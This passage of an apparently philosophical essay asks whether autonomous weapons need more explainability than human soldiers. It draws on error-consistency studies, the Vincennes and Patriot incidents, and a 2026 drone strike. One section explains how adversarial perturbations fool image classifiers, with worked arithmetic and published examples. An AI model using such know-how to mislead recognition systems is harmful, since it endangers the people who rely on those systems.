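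Hill's first example is an extreme one, the fear of writers such as Nick Bostrom that an AI might carry out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. No person's hidden reasoning would lead to that choice. Hill's more ordinary example is discrimination. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, but AI may discover new ways, which would be harder to notice if plausible reasons were given afterwards. The farm truck that a weapon mistakes for a rocket launcher fits this pattern. An officer could foresee that a soldier might confuse irrigation pipes with launch tubes, but she would hardly expect him to fire because the truck was standing on sand.

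The objection also rests on a difference that would matter in a person. Hill says that if new kinds of people appeared who changed as fast as AI does and might care as little about others, nobody should entrust decisions to them either. Conversely, an AI that people had long observed and could predict as well as they predict one another might need no more transparency than a human does.

But Hill offers no measurements, and weapons don't fully fit Hill's description. A network with frozen weights is more stable than a soldier, and its copies are more uniform than the soldiers in any platoon. Machines vary only between different networks or successive versions. Uniformity is also not always safe, since people who share a weakness may all make the same mistake at once. Hill's argument depends mainly on the claim that people's mistakes are easier to foresee.

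### Malfunctions and black boxes

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) give a different argument for a double standard. They reply to Zerilli and colleagues, who think a machine's decisions need only be explained with the kind of reasons people give for their own.

Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8 that crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. Software that adjusted the plane's angle in flight relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor sent a false reading, the software pushed the nose down. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was pitching up and "decided" to correct it is accurate, but it doesn't identify the design flaw, because many different designs could have led to the same false belief. To prevent another crash, investigators needed a design-level explanation, which showed that a single broken sensor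 could bring down the aircraft.

Similarly, "the network believed the truck was a launcher" is true whether the pipes or the sand produced the score. Engineers need to know which one did before they can choose new training photographs.

Design-level explanations can apply to people too. Günther and Kasirzadeh describe a patient whose neurological disorder makes her shout obscenities. The right explanation is the disorder, and it would be misleading to cite a wish to insult anyone. They still defend a higher standard for algorithms, although such cases seem to restore a single standard for people and machines. They argue that engineers can often give a design-level explanation for an algorithm, but scientists know too little about the brain to do so reliably for people. Engineers can also change an algorithm much more easily than anyone can change a brain, which makes people more responsible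 for what algorithms do. Günther and Kasirzadeh treat the higher standard as a default that could be set aside, for instance if it would keep a valuable opaque system out of use.

After a disaster, armed forces already look for causes beyond the soldiers' own reasons, as when the Kunduz inquiry cited fatigue. So an army that wants a design-level explanation of a weapon's mistake is treating soldiers and machines more alike than Günther and Kasirzadeh suggest. Their example also makes the task look easier than it would be for a trained network. Engineers had written the reliance on one sensor into the plane's software, where a reviewer could have found it before the first flight. The recogniser's reliance on sand came from training, so a reviewer could not have found it by reading the code.

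Their other argument concerns networks in which nothing has malfunctioned. They imagine an image recogniser with 1,200 inputs, each representing the colour of a pixel. Somewhere inside, the network combines some of them into a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

and this quantity helps to determine whether the network reports a dog. No ordinary belief, such as that dogs have four legs, corresponds to it. Zerilli and colleagues would accept a statement of what would have changed the answer, perhaps that one pixel was not blue. Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that this may be true of one picture and false of the next. On Dennett's account, which Zerilli and colleagues adopt, people are justified in ascribing a belief to a system only if doing so helps them predict what it will do. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a network a "proper" black box. They conclude that people can explain it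 only at the level of design, and so must hold it to a different standard from people.

This shows that ordinary reasons may be unavailable, but it is weaker evidence that a design-level explanation would help. The formula above is part of the network's design, and no commander could use it to decide where to send a weapon. The design facts that would help her are mostly about training, such as where the launchers in the training photographs were located. An army could disclose those facts without making the network easier to understand.

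### Comparing mistakes on the same images

Researchers can test part of Hill's claim by showing people and networks the same pictures. They measure how much the mistakes overlap with a number called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two observers count as agreeing on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose a soldier and a network each correctly identify the vehicle in 80 per cent of pictures. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on about 64 per cent of the pictures and both wrong on about 4 per cent, so they will agree on 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 76 per cent, that is 8 percentage points more than expected, out of a possible 32, so κ is 0.25. A κ of 1 would mean that they made mistakes on exactly the same pictures.

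In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted pictures in six ways that models were unlikely to have met in training, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. They had 19 people in a laboratory and 58 vision models sort the distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dogs, boats and tools. The best models matched or beat the best people, and were far ahead on three of the distortions. But κ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in earlier work with older models. Models had become much more accurate, but their mistakes had not become more like people's. Li and colleagues think the models probably succeed partly by using the background of a picture, as the weapon did when it came to rely on sand.

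A low κ means little unless we know how much people agree with one another. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) provides that baseline by reanalysing an existing set of experiments on distorted pictures. People's mistakes overlapped more with other people's than with those of almost any model. People's accuracy also declined fairly evenly across the distortions, while models stayed accurate under some and failed badly under others. The overlap between people and convolutional networks, a long-established design, fell almost to zero under heavy blurring or noise.

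These results favour Hill, since an officer's eyesight does seem to be a better guide to her soldiers' mistakes than to a network's. But they don't show that the mistakes are wholly different. Xu and colleagues found that a mild distortion could make an object resemble another specific object, so that several people and some models gave the same wrong answer. Pipes that look like launch tubes may well cause this kind of shared mistake. Xu and colleagues also tested mostly older families of models.

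The evidence is weaker for Hill's claim that AI is diverse. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks with quite different designs made strikingly similar mistakes, while their agreement with people was little better than chance. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reported 823 images of skin that every model in the study misclassified. If every image had been equally likely to cause a mistake, chance would have produced no more than about three. But some images are harder than others, and the paper's title suggests that some are so ambiguous that experts get them wrong too, so the number alone can't show that the models share a flaw. Still, an army that bought recognition systems from several suppliers to avoid a common weakness might get less variety than it expected.

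The people in these experiments sorted everyday objects or examined skin, and they were not under fire. Fear might make soldiers' mistakes more alike, if they all see the threat they expect, or less alike, if only some panic.

### Changes that people would overlook

Some things that would never mislead a person mislead a machine. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway.

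An enemy can also cause such mistakes deliberately. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added a pattern too faint to notice to a photograph of a panda, and a network became more than 99 per cent confident that it was a gibbon. Their explanation is that small changes add up. Near any given image, a network's score changes roughly according to a weighted sum:

change in score ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Here d₁ is the change in the first pixel value and w₁ is how strongly the score responds to it. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a positive weight and darken every pixel with a negative one, so that every term raises the score. If an image has 150,000 pixel values, the weights average 0.002 in size, and the attacker changes each value by 1 per cent of the brightness range, the score rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.002, or 3. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out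 and typically move the score by less than 0.01.

Ordinary testing can miss this weakness for the same reason. Li and colleagues observe that large models now cope well with common noise and blur, but noise that an enemy has calculated is a different problem. Such noise can also be added to physical objects. In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a plastic turtle that a network classified as a rifle from nearly every angle.

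In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that pictures altered to fool neural networks also swayed people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second. Armies have long deceived soldiers with simpler methods, such as inflatable tanks. But an officer can understand why an inflatable tank works, whereas she could study a picture that fools a network and learn nothing about the next one that will.

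### A thousand shooters

Soldiers and autonomous weapons may make the same number of mistakes in very different patterns. Suppose an army sends out 1,000 shooters, each making one decision with a 2 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target. The expected number of wrong attacks is 20, whether the shooters are soldiers or weapons, and whether or not their mistakes are connected.

What the connection changes is how far the total may stray from 20. Mistakes are correlated when they tend to occur together because the shooters share a cause of error, such as a rumour or a set of training photographs. If n is the number of shooters, p the chance that each is wrong and r the correlation between any two shooters' mistakes, the variance of the total is

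np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical day departs from the average. With no correlation, the variance formula reduces to np(1 − p). The rest of the formula is needed because each shooter's mistake makes a mistake by the other 999 more likely.

| Correlation | Expected wrong attacks | Standard deviation | One pattern that fits |
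|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | about 4 | Between 11 and 29 on nearly every day |
| 0.1 | 20 | about 44 | About 118 on one day in six, none on the others |
| 1 | 20 | 140 | 1,000 on one day in fifty, none on the others |

Even a modest correlation makes a bad day about six times as bad as an ordinary one. When shooters are equally accurate, r equals κ, so researchers could estimate r from experiments like those above.

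If copies of one network were all given the same image, their errors would have a correlation of 1. In the field they process images of different trucks on different roads, so their errors will coincide only if something common to their images triggers the same fault, such as sand from a dust storm that covers every road in the region.

The rows of the table lead to about the same total of wrong attacks over a long war, but the timing matters. A thousand wrong attacks in an hour could overwhelm a city's hospitals or start a wider war, and commanders would have no time to react, whereas twenty a day would leave them time to change the orders.

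But correlated mistakes can be easier to stop. Suppose the army launches its weapons ten at a time and checks what each group has hit before sending the next. If all the weapons would be wrong on the same days, the army sees ten wrong attacks and cancels the other 990. The expected number of wrong attacks falls from 20 a day to 0.2. Independent mistakes wouldn't give such a clear warning. This works only if the army can find out what the weapons hit, which it may not be able to do.

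Engineers can also repair a shared flaw in every copy. After the Boeing software contributed to a second crash, which killed 157 people in Ethiopia in March 2019, regulators grounded the whole fleet and Boeing changed the software to compare readings from two sensors. No army could correct a habit of perception in thousands of soldiers so thoroughly. In the study by Li and colleagues, further training on the distortions raised one model's accuracy from 25 to 67 per cent on pictures covered with stickers, and from 45 to 81 per cent on the mosaics. But updates can also spread faults. In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers.

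### How a mistake spread through the *Vincennes*

People share causes of error too, and unlike most machines they can pass on a mistake by talking. Writers usually cite the warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner, as an example of misplaced trust or distrust in a combat system. Readers of the US Navy's 1988 inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, can also trace one false belief through the crew.

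On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The crew knew that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian airliners also used. When Iran Air Flight 655 took off from there, a sailor checking its identification signal briefly picked up a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground. Crew members reported over the ship's internal circuit that the plane was an F-14.

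The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. As it came closer, sailors reported that it was descending and gaining speed, although the ship's own recordings show that it was climbing. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, the captain fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on the plane.

The inquiry concluded that crew members had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected, which it called "scenario fulfillment". The first report partly caused the later ones that seemed to confirm it. Because the crew's errors were so highly correlated, having many people watch the screens gave the captain little more protection than having one person watch them.

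The captain of the *Sides*, an American frigate nearby, was tracking the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. The false belief was stronger in one crew than in the other. Such a difference may be typical of rumour and fear, which spread between people in contact, whereas copies of a network can share a fault without communicating.

Weapons that watch each other could be vulnerable in both ways. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes how Russia's V2U drones use visual markings to coordinate as a group. If one drone based its choice of target on another's, it could also copy that drone's mistakes. It is not clear whether the V2U chooses targets this way.

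### The Patriot crews of 2003

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the air-defence system's software misclassified aircraft that its radar had detected, and the operators accepted the classifications. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the software classified the descending plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

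The crew thought the missile was heading for them. They sent a signal to check whether the contact was friendly and got no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they had only indirect contact with headquarters. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board the Tornado. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its course was changing.

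Engineers had based the rules for recognising such missiles on many kinds found around the world instead of on those Iraq might have. The Army had also taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed to the scale of the operation. Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in an area with about 60 Patriot units. Each unit could observe the same friendly aircraft, so the software had millions of opportunities to be wrong, and even a very rare fault was likely to appear.

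This was old-fashioned software with rules that engineers had written, and the inquiry could explain the design fault. Günther and Kasirzadeh would be right that such an explanation was more useful than "the system believed it was a missile". But the crew still fired on the Tornado, even though experts could explain the system. A warning about false alarms, a working link to headquarters or an order to wait might have helped the crew more.

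The crew could have been a valuable check, because people and machines tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a person and a machine are each wrong 2 per cent of the time, and a weapon fires only if both independently approve. The chance that both wrongly approve is

p² + rp(1 − p)

If the mistakes are unrelated, this gives 0.4 wrong attacks in 1,000 decisions instead of 20. At a correlation of 0.4, the top of the range that Li and colleagues found, it gives about 8. Unfamiliar mistakes are an advantage here, although Hill treats them as a danger. A fully autonomous weapon cannot gain this benefit.

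It also disappears if the person just follows the machine, as the Patriot crew did. In one of several experiments Buijsman reports, professional recruiters assessed job candidates less well with an AI assistant that was 85 per cent accurate than with one that was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort. In another, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86 per cent of the time. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time, against 55.5 per cent for people without help, because they usually kept to their first answer when the AI disagreed. Pairing a person with a machine therefore doesn't guarantee that either will correct the other.

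### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. That day, *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026) cited the regional emergency service's count of two dead and nine injured. A third person also died. Seven weeks later *The New York Times* reported that the drone had been operating without human control.

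Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the newspaper's evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. This one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones, and could read the unencrypted data on the one from this strike. The computer held pictures of the terrain and code. Ukrainian experts said the code showed which kinds of target the drone's makers had trained it to attack. Operators apparently programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and left it to find a final target there, such as a propane tank.

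According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before it reached the tanks, killing Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kateryna Bondar, who also wrote the study of Russian drones, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

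The evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. Meduza notes that the newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Even so, the missing antennas and the lack of radio signals make the account of its autonomy credible.

If that account is right, the fatal error was probably in steering, not recognition, so even a perfect explanation of how the drone picked out propane tanks would not have saved anyone. The experts could also read the list of target types in the drone's code, whereas investigators could not read such a list in a soldier's brain. Human pilots fly remote-controlled drones into buildings too, so the mistake is not unique to machines.

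What the operators told the drone to attack contributed to the deaths as much as the drone's error did. If it had worked perfectly, it would have flown into a fuel tank at a city petrol station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*) observes that the operators had chosen a category of target rather than a victim, and that the drone exploded near sheltering civilians. He wants a treaty with enforceable duties for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. A rule that kept such drones away from towns would have protected these three people whatever the cause of the error.

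The strike also suggests that engineers may not be able to find a flaw and repair it in every copy. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that if a drone is out of contact, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even afterwards. Ukrainian investigators learned about these drones from ones that had failed to explode. The Russian engineers who could correct the fault may have learned less about it than the Ukrainian investigators did.

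### Explanation, testing or limits on use

Some philosophers think better testing is the answer to unfamiliar mistakes. Buijsman describes several who hold that an AI system needs no explanation if it is reliable enough. Maya Krishnan, for instance, argues that people can detect discrimination by examining a system's results without knowing how it reaches them. By the same reasoning, an army could discover that a weapon relies on sand from its results alone.

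But if nobody thinks of varying the ground, a large number of tests can be misleading, for the reason that made the thousand shooters' total so variable. If the results of n test scenes are correlated, they are worth only about

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent scenes. With 3,000 scenes and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten. A weapon could pass 3,000 tests in the same desert and leave its testers knowing little about how it performs on a coast. They need variety more than numbers, and even a heat map too unreliable for an inquiry could help them choose what to vary.

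Buijsman argues that explanations also help after a failure, when people need to know what to change. But he accepts that current explanations of AI often don't tell them this, and he doesn't want to forbid opaque systems altogether. He proposes using them in supporting roles, where a person can explain the final decision without relying on the AI's reasoning, and avoiding uses where AI largely replaces the person who decides. An autonomous weapon replaces the person who decides on each individual target, so his proposal would restrict it more than a recogniser that advises a soldier.

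Limits on use, such as the ICRC's proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians, can reduce the harm from mistakes that nobody foresaw. Launching only a few weapons at a time limits the damage if they all fail together. But such limits also make the weapons less useful, and an army under pressure will be tempted to relax them. The case for an explainability requirement is therefore strongest where an army wants to use a weapon in varied surroundings, among civilians and in large numbers.

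To test Hill's objection directly, researchers would have to count unexpected mistakes. Experienced officers and engineers would first list the kinds of mistake they expected from a group of soldiers and from several networks, and how often they expected each kind. The researchers would then show both groups filmed scenes from places unlike those in their training, such as a snowy port or a crowded market, and count the mistakes that were not on the list. If the networks made many more of these than the soldiers did, Hill would have evidence that human opacity is easier to tolerate. If the soldiers made as many, the second premise would look much stronger.

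As in a test with planted flaws, the researchers could also give some teams of engineers explanation software and the training photographs, but less time for further tests. If those teams were still surprised less often, that would support an explainability requirement. A tie would favour rules that demand varied testing and let the testers choose the method. The researchers would need scenes from many different places, because all the scenes from one snowy port share the same snow.
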